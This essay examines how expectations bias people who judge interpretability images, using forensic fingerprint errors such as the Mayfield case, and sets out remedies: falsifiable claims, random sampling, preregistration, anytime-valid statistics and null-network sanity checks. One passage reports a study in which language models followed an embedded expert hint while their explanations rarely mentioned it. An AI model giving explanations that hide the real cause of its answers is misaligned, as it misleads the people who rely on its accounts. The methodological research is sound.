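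Experts in the subject of the pictures seem to have some protection. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations reduced accuracy on average, and reduced it most for non-experts. Familiarity also changes how people judge explanations. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people a classifier's decisions about handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. The digits were either familiar ones or those of Kannada, an Indian script. There were large differences between the two sets of digits in how correct and helpful people found the explanations and how long they spent on them.

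Interpretability researchers may not get the same protection. A birder can ignore a bad explanation because they can identify the bird without it, but nobody can tell what a neuron in the middle of a network detects just by looking at it. Researchers know more about how the methods fail, which should help, and they have usually seen many more of these images than a volunteer with a few minutes' training. But when they judge what a neuron detects, they are in roughly the same position as the participants who weren't sure they could solve the problem.

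Interpretability researchers also tend to have a stake in the answer, unlike the volunteers. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants, who were also laypeople, judged the same brain study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and poor when it did not. Measuring such effects among interpretability researchers would require giving them claims about networks whose workings only the experimenter knows, varying what they expect to find, and counting their errors. None of the studies above did this, but forensic scientists have run similar experiments on working examiners.

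## What forensic science found about examiner bias

Forensic scientists have studied examiner bias most closely in fingerprint work. The evidence comes from one notorious error, which investigators analyzed point by point, and from experiments, many of them small.

### How examiners compare fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner compares two prints. The latent print is one that somebody left by accident, for instance at a crime scene. It typically shows perhaps a fifth of the finger, and a wrinkled surface or a sideways slip of the finger can distort it. The exemplar comes from a known person, usually under controlled conditions such as during an arrest, and is normally much clearer.

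The FBI and many other laboratories examine fingerprints in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The Office of the Inspector General, which investigates failures within the US Department of Justice, including the FBI, explains these steps in *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*. The examiner first analyzes the latent print by itself and notes its features, chiefly the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. A whole finger may have 75 to 175 such points. The examiner then compares the print with the exemplar, looking for the same points in the same positions with the same number of ridges between them, and evaluates whether one finger made both prints. A second examiner verifies the conclusion.

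Examiners have to use judgment as soon as they look at a latent print. A ridge that seems to stop may end in the skin, or the finger may not have left a mark there. Neighboring ridges tend to bend inward to fill the space after a true ending, but this can be hard to see on a blurred print. The examiner must also decide which differences between the prints matter, since one finger can leave marks that look different. Under an FBI rule, a single unexplained difference rules out a match, but the examiner decides what counts as an explanation.

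Analysis of the latent print comes first because the clear ridges of an exemplar can lead an examiner to see ridges in a murky latent print that aren't there. Some experienced examiners still go back and forth between the prints and revise their first reading. The clearer print can also help them notice a real feature, so this practice isn't obviously wrong. But an examiner may be unable to tell whether the exemplar helped them notice a real feature or suggested one that isn't there.

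### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sought help abroad. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print from the bag and settled on the fourth, which belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

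The Spanish police told the FBI on April 13 that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its match and arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, according to the Inspector General, an independent expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification and later apologized to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

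Part of the explanation is that ten points in the latent print happened to be broadly consistent with both men's fingers. The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. It picks the closest matches from more than 470 million prints, so if the true source isn't in the database, it returns the wrong prints most likely to fool an examiner. One expert who had served on a certification board told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications there, and that all but one involved a computer search.

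The rest of the explanation is more relevant to anyone who judges images. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* describes how the examiner reasoned backward from Mayfield's print to the latent one, which it calls circular reasoning. Of the 15 matching points he charted, five had no counterpart in Daoud's finger, and the investigators and their consultants found little or no support for those five in the latent print itself. He apparently began to see them after finding ten real similarities.

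The computer search left a record that supports this account. To run it, the examiner marked seven points on the latent print before he saw Mayfield's. After seeing that print, he changed the type or position of five points, which brought them closer to Mayfield's. Comparison with Daoud's print later showed that he had been right the first time about four of those five. The FBI didn't require examiners to write down their analysis, so without the search nobody could have known what he saw first. He told the investigators that he habitually ignored his original markings when he compared prints.

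He and the unit chief also relied on much finer details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges. None of these corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. The unit chief had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but they appeared in only one of Mayfield's exemplars and were missing from another made the same day. The investigators concluded that the examiners had counted small details that agreed and attributed those that didn't to distortion. They cite a useful question from Interpol's fingerprint guidelines, which is whether the examiner would have counted a disagreement between the two prints in this blurred area.

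The original error seems to have come from the prints rather than from prejudice against Muslims. The examiner said that when he declared the match, he knew only an FBI number and which finger it was, and investigators found no records to contradict him. Background information may have helped the error survive. By the time the Spanish police objected, the laboratory knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted to the Inspector General that the laboratory might have been more skeptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from television commercials.

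It is harder to say how much the later experts deferred to the FBI. Several members of an international panel thought that knowing the first conclusion had tainted the verification. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert had no reason to protect an FBI colleague and still agreed. That argument is weakened by the expert's later account of his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", which suggests he knew the FBI's conclusion.

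### Experts who judged their own old cases again

The Mayfield case shows that circular reasoning can happen, but investigators studied it because it had gone wrong. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested the effect of context directly in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, using five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had agreed months before to be tested at an unannounced time, so they didn't know that this was the test.

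Only one expert called the prints a match again. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide. Two other experts, who had heard no story about the prints, confirmed all five matches.

The study had no comparison group of experts who judged their old cases again without a story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners given the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five experts would change their conclusions about once in 2,200 tries. That many changes would be more likely if these prints were harder than average, but inconsistency alone is an unlikely explanation. The strength of the story is a bigger problem, because a colleague had in effect told the experts the answer, and examiners rarely get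 such a strong hint in real cases.

In a second experiment published the same year, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary hints, either that the suspect had confessed or that the suspect had a verified alibi. Six examiners made 48 judgments about prints from their own past cases, half of which they had originally called matches and half exclusions (prints from different fingers). Five of the 24 past matches changed, four to exclusions and one to "cannot decide". One of the 24 past exclusions became a match.

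That makes six changes in 48, or 12.5%. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, give the figure as 17%. Both figures could be right if four of the changes were among 24 judgments made with a misleading hint and two were among 24 made without one. The hints would then have doubled the rate of change, but the difference between four and two is far too small to rule out chance.

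### Ostrum's criticism

The two experiments became part of an argument about whether laboratories should change their procedures. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret crime-scene evidence before seeing a suspect's profile, and cited research on bias in other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, replied in 2009 that the studies showed much less than the proposal suggested.

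Four of the eight studies had tested students. In one of those, 48 forensic science students showed no effect of context. Another study reanalyzed the two 2006 experiments by Dror and his co-authors, which tested five and six people. The remaining one tested 180 mental health experts and found no significant bias. Ostrum accepted that context might influence fingerprint examiners in some situations, but he noted that the changes ran mostly toward exclusion. Experts had seldom declared a match because of a hint, and a false match is the error most likely to convict an innocent person. He wanted more research on the size of the problem before anyone tried to fix it.

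Much of this is right, but the evidence about direction is weaker. All five experts who heard the Madrid story had originally judged the prints a match, and the story gave them reason to doubt it, so their judgments could move in only one direction. In the experiment with confessions and alibis, judgments could change in either direction, and the six changes split five to one. If matches and exclusions were equally likely to change, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The data therefore don't show whether experts are harder to push toward a match than away from one.

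Krane and colleagues answered that some of the students were better qualified than Ostrum thought. In a handwriting study from 1984, all 12 participants were part-time students, but four were also qualified to testify in court and the others had finished their training. Six of the 12 received incriminating background information and handwriting samples from one suspect. Four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had forged three checks. The other six didn't get this information, and all of them were right. But they also had samples from three suspects, so the study can't separate the effect of the background information from the effect of having more suspects to compare.

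They also argued that a rate of one wrong match in 48 judgments, about 2%, was high enough to justify precautions. That figure is weak evidence, because only the 24 past exclusions could have turned into wrong matches, and one in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%. Their better argument was that hiding a suspect's profile until the analyst has recorded an interpretation takes little effort, so the evidence for doing it doesn't need to be overwhelming.

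### Later evidence

A later systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), counted 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. This makes it much harder to argue that the problem is limited to fingerprints. But a count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is or how often it changes a real case. Curley had previously criticized the reviewed studies for small samples and uncertain relevance to ordinary casework.

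Studies have repeatedly found that context influences examiners more when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which extraneous information affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of distorted bite marks more than clear ones. They also describe an experiment on the kind of computer search that misled the FBI. Researchers shuffled the list of candidate prints before giving it to examiners, who took the order to be the computer's ranking. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

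In Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment, 149 people recruited online saw a surveillance camera image of a criminal alongside photographs of three people whom facial recognition software had supposedly suggested. Participants rated how similar each face was to the criminal's, from 1 to 7, and then picked the culprit or said it was none of the three. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a similarity score presented as the software's, and in the other, a detail about the candidate's past. The last column of the table covers only the participants who picked someone.

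| Information attached to the face | Mean similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Software score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Software score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Software score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score made a face look more like the criminal's, but it didn't make people more likely to pick that face. A criminal record had a large effect on whom people picked. Its effect on how similar the faces looked was less certain. The similarity rating was higher than for the Coast Guard veteran, but the overall difference among the three biographical details was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Stewart and Kukucka can't say why scores and records worked differently. Race may have played a part, since all the faces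 in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, or a story may be more persuasive than a number.

The participants were laypeople, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read. Stewart and Kukucka think inattention weakened the effects. It may also explain why an airtight alibi made so little difference, since some participants could have noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

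Biasing information can also be correct. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, then asked whether a face belonged to the person in the video. When it did, people who had been given a statement saying so were more accurate and more confident. Stewart and Kukucka still argue against giving examiners all the available information, because an examiner who is right because of a hint has contributed nothing of their own, and a court may then count the same evidence twice. For example, if detectives suspect a man because of his criminal record, and the examiner matches his print because of that record, the two conclusions seem independent even though both rest on the record.

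### Why trying harder may not be enough

Kukucka and other researchers surveyed 403 forensic examiners and found that many regarded bias as a concern for the field, but few thought it affected their own judgments. Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory, once had similar confidence in his profession. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes how he urged Dror not to waste time on the experiment with old cases because he was certain that the experts wouldn't change their minds.

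Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower can't remove this kind of bias. Expectations influence what people notice before they start to reason about it, and people are usually unaware of this, so they don't know there is anything to resist. He adds that trying to suppress a bias can make it stronger, much as trying not to think of something brings it to mind. He also argues that experience doesn't protect examiners, because experienced examiners rely more on their expectations.

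The explanation is plausible, but the forensic evidence for it is weaker than Dror's confident wording suggests. The five experts who heard the Madrid story were told to ignore it, but four changed their answers anyway. Such an instruction therefore isn't a reliable safeguard, although it may have helped a little, which the study couldn't test without an uninstructed group. The researchers who found no significant bias among 180 mental health experts suggested that practicing evaluators might be actively trying to be objective. The evidence on experience is also mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which biasing information affected crime scene investigators and students equally, but in a test of fingerprint verification, context swayed specialists less than novices.

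Even if effort does help, an outsider can't check how hard an examiner tried, but can check whether the examiner had seen the suspect's criminal record. According to research that Dror cites, examiners see it in over 40% of fingerprint cases.

### What carries over to explanation images

A label such as "ear detector" can influence someone looking at a blurry feature visualization in much the same way that Mayfield's clear exemplar influenced the fingerprint examiners. Clear photographs can have the same effect. If a row of top-activating images shows cats' ears, an evaluator is likely to see two vague curves in the optimized image beside them as ears too. An evaluator who then cites the optimized image as confirmation of the photographs is doing the double counting that worries Stewart and Kukucka.

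Searching through many units for a match also carries the same risk as searching a large forensic database. Suppose a researcher looks through 10,000 units for one that detects ears, and one unit in 1,000 happens to produce an ear-like image for some other reason. About ten images will look right even if the network has no ear detector, and the researcher will naturally show the best of them. Researchers therefore need stronger evidence for a unit they found by looking for a resemblance than for one they chose without seeing its image.

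Dror uses the term "forensic degrees of freedom" for the discretion examiners have, and argues that more discretion gives bias more opportunity. Interpretability researchers probably have more of it than fingerprint examiners do. An examiner is usually stuck with the latent print that the police found, while a researcher whose heatmap looks unclear can try another method, layer, color scale or photograph. Researchers also have no standard rule that obliges them to abandon a claim over one unexplained difference. If a heatmap marks a cat's ears and also a patch of carpet, the researcher can take the ears as evidence and call the carpet noise. Interpol's question is a useful check here. If the map had marked the carpet and only faintly marked the ears, would the researcher have dismissed the ears as noise?

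### Where the analogy fails

Most of the forensic experiments changed the information around the evidence. An examiner can assess a fingerprint without hearing about a confession and lose nothing useful. An explanation image is harder to handle because the evidence itself is persuasive. If a heatmap program merely traces edges, an evaluator who doesn't know what the researcher hopes to find will still see color on the ears. Hiding labels and hypotheses can reduce contextual bias, but an unfaithful image will remain just as convincing.

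The Mayfield case is closer to this problem than the experiments are, because the ten real similarities would have tempted even an examiner who knew nothing about the case to declare a match. But that print did come from someone's finger, and examiners had to determine whose. A program generates an explanation image using settings that a researcher chose, and the image may depend very little on the network. Even if evaluators all agree that an image shows ears, they may learn nothing about what the network does.

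Mistakes are also harder to define in interpretability than in fingerprint matching, where a print either came from Mayfield's finger or didn't. A unit might respond to ears in most photographs and to folded napkins in a few, so the label "ear detector" would be partly right. This is one reason not to carry over error rates from forensic studies. Those studies show that experts can be swayed and suggest when this is most likely, but they don't show how often it happens in interpretability.

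Interpretability researchers can test some claims by experiment, an advantage fingerprint examiners lack in real cases. Examiners can practice on prints from known fingers, and laboratories use such prints in proficiency tests, but in real cases examiners rarely find out who left the print. The investigators could reconstruct the FBI's mistake in such detail only because the Spanish police had found Daoud. An interpretability researcher can cover the ears in a photograph of a cat, run the same network again and see whether its "cat" score falls. Researchers can also build a classifier around a rule they chose themselves, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves, and check whether an explanation recovers it. When such an experiment can settle a claim, it is better evidence than inspecting the image, however carefully.

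Such experiments have limits. A network built around a known rule is usually simpler than the one people want to understand, so an explanation method that works on it may fail on the more complex network. Covering a cat's ears also makes the photograph unusual, which may itself contribute to a fall in the score. The forensic experience is most relevant to broad claims about what a unit detects across thousands of images, because someone will probably still have to look at pictures and decide what they have in common.

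This procedure also requires someone other than the examiner to control what the examiner sees, and interpretability research often has no such person. In a crime laboratory, a colleague can hold back the suspect's print until the examiner has recorded what the latent print shows. An interpretability researcher may come up with the hypothesis, make the images, choose which ones to show and then judge them. Nobody can then keep the expected answer from the researcher, so the only protection left is what the researcher wrote down before looking at the images.

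## Fixing the claim and the sample before looking at the images

Before making any images, researchers can write down their exact claim, which images they will look at, and what result would prove the claim wrong. Others can then check whether they followed this plan.

### Writing a claim that can fail

"This unit detects dog heads" is very hard to prove wrong. If the unit also responds to teddy bears, the researcher can say that teddy bears look like dogs. If it ignores poodles, the researcher can say that no detector is perfect. Following Leavitt and Morcos's advice to state claims as falsifiable hypotheses takes some work here, starting with what "detects" means. Suppose the researcher counts the unit as active on a photograph when its activation is more than half the highest value it reached on a separate set of 10,000 photographs. The claim could then look like this:

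| What the researcher tests | Prediction | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of dog heads, of many breeds and from many angles | Active on at least 80 | Active on 79 or fewer |
| 100 photographs each of cat heads, dogs with their heads out of frame, and furry objects | Active on at most 10 in each group | Active on 11 or more in any group |
| Covering part of the dog | Covering the head lowers the activation at least twice as much as covering an equal area of the body | A smaller difference |
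| Disabling the unit | The network's scores for dog breeds fall more than when the researcher disables any of 20 random units in the same layer | Any of the 20 has as large an effect |

The photographs that should not activate the unit matter most, because they distinguish the claim from other explanations. Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that leads the network to choose a masculine word could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Only a sentence from outside that text, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, can show which. Similarly, photographs of dog heads can't show whether a unit responds to heads or to fur.

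The researcher should also include a random sample of ordinary photographs, because a low error rate can still produce many errors. Suppose dog heads appear in 2% of photographs, and the unit activates on 90% of those but also on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 photographs, it activates on 180 with dog heads and 490 without. So 73% of the photographs that activate the unit contain no dog head, even though the five that activate it most strongly might all contain one.

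Feature visualizations are a poor substitute for covering part of an image and measuring how a unit's activation changes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) tested whether people could predict the change. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% of the time with no visualizations. Simpler kinds of images helped about as much.

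Disabling the unit also tests whether the network uses it to recognize dogs, since a unit can respond to dog heads without having much effect on the output. The comparison with 20 random units is necessary because disabling almost any unit may lower the scores a little. If the unit were no different from the others, it would still have the largest effect about 5% of the time (1 in 21).

Suppose the unit is active on 93 of the dog heads, but also on 47 cat heads, 58 headless dogs and 41 furry objects. The claim about dog heads has failed. The researcher may well suspect that the unit responds to fur, but needs new photographs to test this, because the idea came from the old ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, makes the same argument for numerical thresholds, since without them a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Its own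 criteria exclude feature visualizations as "not falsifiable".

### Choices that can change the picture

Interpretability researchers can justify several choices of unit, layer, photograph, method, settings and color scale. These choices are researcher degrees of freedom, similar to Dror's forensic degrees of freedom. With four methods, three layers, two ways of combining the color channels and four color scales, a researcher can make 96 versions of the heatmap for one photograph.

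Some of these choices seem cosmetic but change what a heatmap appears to show. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), Tětková, Dreier and colleagues made heatmaps for networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains. If a program scales each heatmap separately, the strongest pixel always gets the darkest color, so a map of tiny values looks as decisive as a map of large ones. They recommend one scale for the whole set, based on the 99th percentile of its values so that a few extreme pixels don't wash out the rest. Some rules for merging the red, green and blue channels discard minus signs, which makes evidence against an answer look the same as evidence for it.

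The best measurement of how much such choices matter concerns circuits, the small sets of connections that supposedly produce a behavior. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task: working out that if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, that person is Mary. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and a program turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and location. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and two of those picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

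Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their location, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. Circuits were also more consistent than random sets of connections of the same size, so the method does find something. Fixing one choice did little to solve the problem, since the statements still differed 59.4% of the time with the most influential choice held constant. The study covers one small model and counts every combination of choices equally, while real analysts probably favor some over others. Still, it shows that researchers can reach contradictory conclusions without cherry-picking.

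### Showing a random sample

A researcher who tries many versions can easily find a good-looking picture of nothing. Suppose a unit is meaningless, but each picture of it has a 10% chance of looking compelling. With 20 independent pictures, the chance that at least one looks compelling is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. Variants of one picture tend to resemble each other, which lowers the figure, but researchers can often make far more than 20. With 200 independent pictures, even a 1% chance for each gives 87%.

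Statisticians have a standard correction for running many tests and reporting the one that succeeds. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) describes a researcher who tests 20 colors of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one for green. To claim that at least one color is linked to acne, the researcher should test each color at a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%. Evaluators can't adjust how easily images persuade them in the same way, so it is better not to let the researcher choose the images.

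For a claim about a method, the researcher can number all the units and pick some with a random number generator. For a claim about one unit, the photographs should be picked this way. The researcher then shows every image picked, including the blank and confusing ones. The sample size also matters. If four randomly drawn heatmaps all mark the ears, the method could still be marking them in as few as 47% of photographs, at 95% confidence. If 30 out of 30 do, that minimum rises to 90% at the same confidence level.

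Hand-picking units doesn't always distort the result much. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could use images to predict what would activate a unit. Participants did slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and a random sample would have taken little extra work.

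### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show why auditors often fail to catch cherry-picking by checking a researcher's work. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's true criterion, such as changing the fewest facts.

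In one simulation, a provider wanted to hide explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationships. For each person in a standard dataset, a program generated ten explanations, and the provider chose one. The auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual circumstances, the auditor could rank the ten and see that it often hadn't. When the provider claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest facts, the first ten cases all fit the claim, but eight of the first 100 did not.

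At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding nothing, and needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Checking more cases won't help if the provider looks at the explanations and then announces a criterion that favors the ones it likes.

Quality scores didn't expose the selection either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without a ban on changing the sensitive facts. In 25 pairs, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer facts on average, so they looked better by that measure. Variation between random seeds was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking.

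The experiments used tables of personal data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to images, but the main problem does. An auditor can rerun a researcher's code and get the published heatmap without learning that the researcher made and discarded 19 others. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend rules set beforehand, such as a declared list of seeds, results averaged over several seeds, a stated computing budget and shared standards within an industry. An auditor can check that a researcher used seeds 1 to 10 as promised much more easily than that seed 7,316 wasn't picked for its result.

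### Preregistration and its critics

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before a study begins. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed it for natural language processing, where it was rare. A typical plan states the hypothesis, the measurements, the analysis, the rules for excluding data and how much data the researchers will collect. Researchers may depart from it if they report what they changed and why. For explanation images, the plan should also fix the settings, the color scale and the sampling method. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan, so a study of a claim about dog heads would be just as publishable if the claim failed.

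Some interpretability researchers now preregister their hypotheses and publish the failures. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that both of its preregistered hypotheses failed. One was that a language model's stated confidence would rise when a user tried to persuade it of something misleading, but its confidence fell. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, reports the reverse of the predicted result. These cases don't prove that preregistration made the researchers more honest, since honest researchers may be more likely to preregister.

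*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case against preregistration as a dialogue. If preregistered work has more prestige, supervisors may steer students toward safe, predictable hypotheses and away from exploration. People who have publicly predicted a result may also defend it harder, worsening their confirmation bias. And a researcher can look at the data first, register only the hypothesis that fits and present it as a prediction. Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false result could do serious harm, such as research on medical or legal systems.

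Researchers need room to explore. The statisticians Gelman and Loken, quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. The usual view is that exploration needs no preregistration as long as researchers label it and test what they find on new data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis this way, and has a useful category for tests that the researchers thought of late but whose rule they wrote down before seeing the result. Interpretability researchers can usually test their exploratory findings easily by running the same network on new photographs.

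A plan can also be biased. If every photograph of a dog head in the planned sample also shows grass, a grass detector may pass the test for dog heads. A plan also cannot make an unfaithful heatmap method faithful, so researchers still need to test the method on null networks, which lack the learned mechanism the heatmaps are supposed to show.

Rubin argues that readers don't need to know the original plan if researchers justify their methods, share their data and code, and show that other reasonable analyses lead to the same conclusion. Mahale's study partly supports him, because running thousands of combinations exposed the disagreement without anyone needing to know what an analyst first intended. But a program judged those results. A plan made beforehand is more valuable when a person has to look at each picture, because nobody will check thousands of combinations that way.

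### A study that held back its test data

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, separated exploration from confirmation by dividing the data. The study tested whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they later explain it. When multiple-choice questions included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that encoded which option the expert had chosen, and tested whether editing the activity along it affected the explanation.

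Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop the method, a second to settle the remaining choices, and a third as the test set, which was analyzed only once for each model. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how accurately the expert's option could be read there, not by whether the edit worked. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the rule for passing in advance. A second direction was fitted with the labels scrambled, so that it carried no information about the expert's choice. The claim passed only if this scrambled direction produced clearly less than half the effect of the real one.

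In one model, the real direction encoded the expert's option very accurately and had a statistically clear effect. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the claim failed.

Results from a fourth model show why the test set was worth holding back. On the questions used to settle choices, one kind of edit had an effect of +0.0018, with a confidence interval above zero. An effect of 1 would match actually changing the option the expert named. On the test set, the edit's effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

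A different kind of edit did pass in that model. But a separate check showed that the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled one, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the problem, and did not change the rule. A rule fixed in advance can still pass a flawed comparison, but readers can see that nobody adjusted it to fit the result.

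### Changing course during a test

Fixing the sample size can be wasteful. If a supposed dog head detector responds to the first 30 cat heads, there is little point in testing 70 more. But a researcher who keeps checking and stops when the results look good is more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when run once, running it at ten evenly spaced points during data collection raises that rate to about 19%.

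*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a statistical method called a confidence sequence to interpretability experiments. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason, which is why statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

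The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. If the total permitted error is $\delta$, trial $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval extends on either side of the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the score is the share of photographs in which covering the dog's head lowers the activation more than covering its body. After 100 photographs, this interval, which allows for stopping early, extends 26 percentage points either way. A comparable interval for a sample size fixed at 100 would be narrower, extending 14 points either way.

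A version based on betting needs far fewer trials when the scores vary little. In it, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average, and we rule out a value once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. Asiaee used both versions to test whether 13 components of GPT-2 small accounted for at least 90% of its performance on the task about Mary and John. The simple version needed 1,875 trials to confirm this, and the betting version needed 102.

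The researcher can also look for failures. Suppose furry objects make up 10% of the photographs that the claim covers, and early results suggest that the unit responds to them incorrectly. The researcher can make them 40% of the later photographs if each one then counts a quarter as much and each of the others counts one and a half times as much. The weighted average still describes the original mix. The researcher must decide how to sample each photograph before seeing its result. This approach is better for finding failures than for confirming a good score. In one of Asiaee's tests, concentrating on suspected weak points raised the number of trials needed for confirmation from 64 to 131.

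Searching through many units still requires a correction for multiple comparisons, just as testing many colors of jelly bean does. The claim, the score, the threshold and the mix of photographs also have to stay fixed. Asiaee points out that these precautions don't show whether the score measures the right thing. A researcher could establish with high confidence that a heatmap's hottest pixel usually falls on the dog's head, but that may reveal very little about the network, as the Pointing Game showed.

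## Testing the method on networks that have nothing to explain

A researcher can fix the claim, the settings and the sample in advance and still use a method that would mark the ears on any photograph of a cat. The researcher can check for this by running the same method on a null network, which lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest null network has the same design as the trained network but random weights, so it has learned nothing about cats. If the null network's heatmap also marks the ears, the original heatmap is no evidence that the trained network relies on them.

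### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of this kind on popular heatmap methods. For the first, they made heatmaps for Inception v3, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. They then replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights were left. At each stage they made the heatmaps again and measured how closely the new ones resembled the originals. They also randomized each layer on its own, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing.

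For the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained new networks on them. Large networks can memorize such labels. The new networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new images. Their heatmaps can't reveal a real connection between a digit's shape and its label, because the training data contained none.

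| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more broken up |
| Guided Backprop | Map stayed the same | Map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object stayed visible | Outline of the digit stayed visible |

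The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values at each layer as it works back from the output to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

The methods in the last row gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value, or do something similar. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so the map is blank there whatever the network does. The shape of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the gradients are random.

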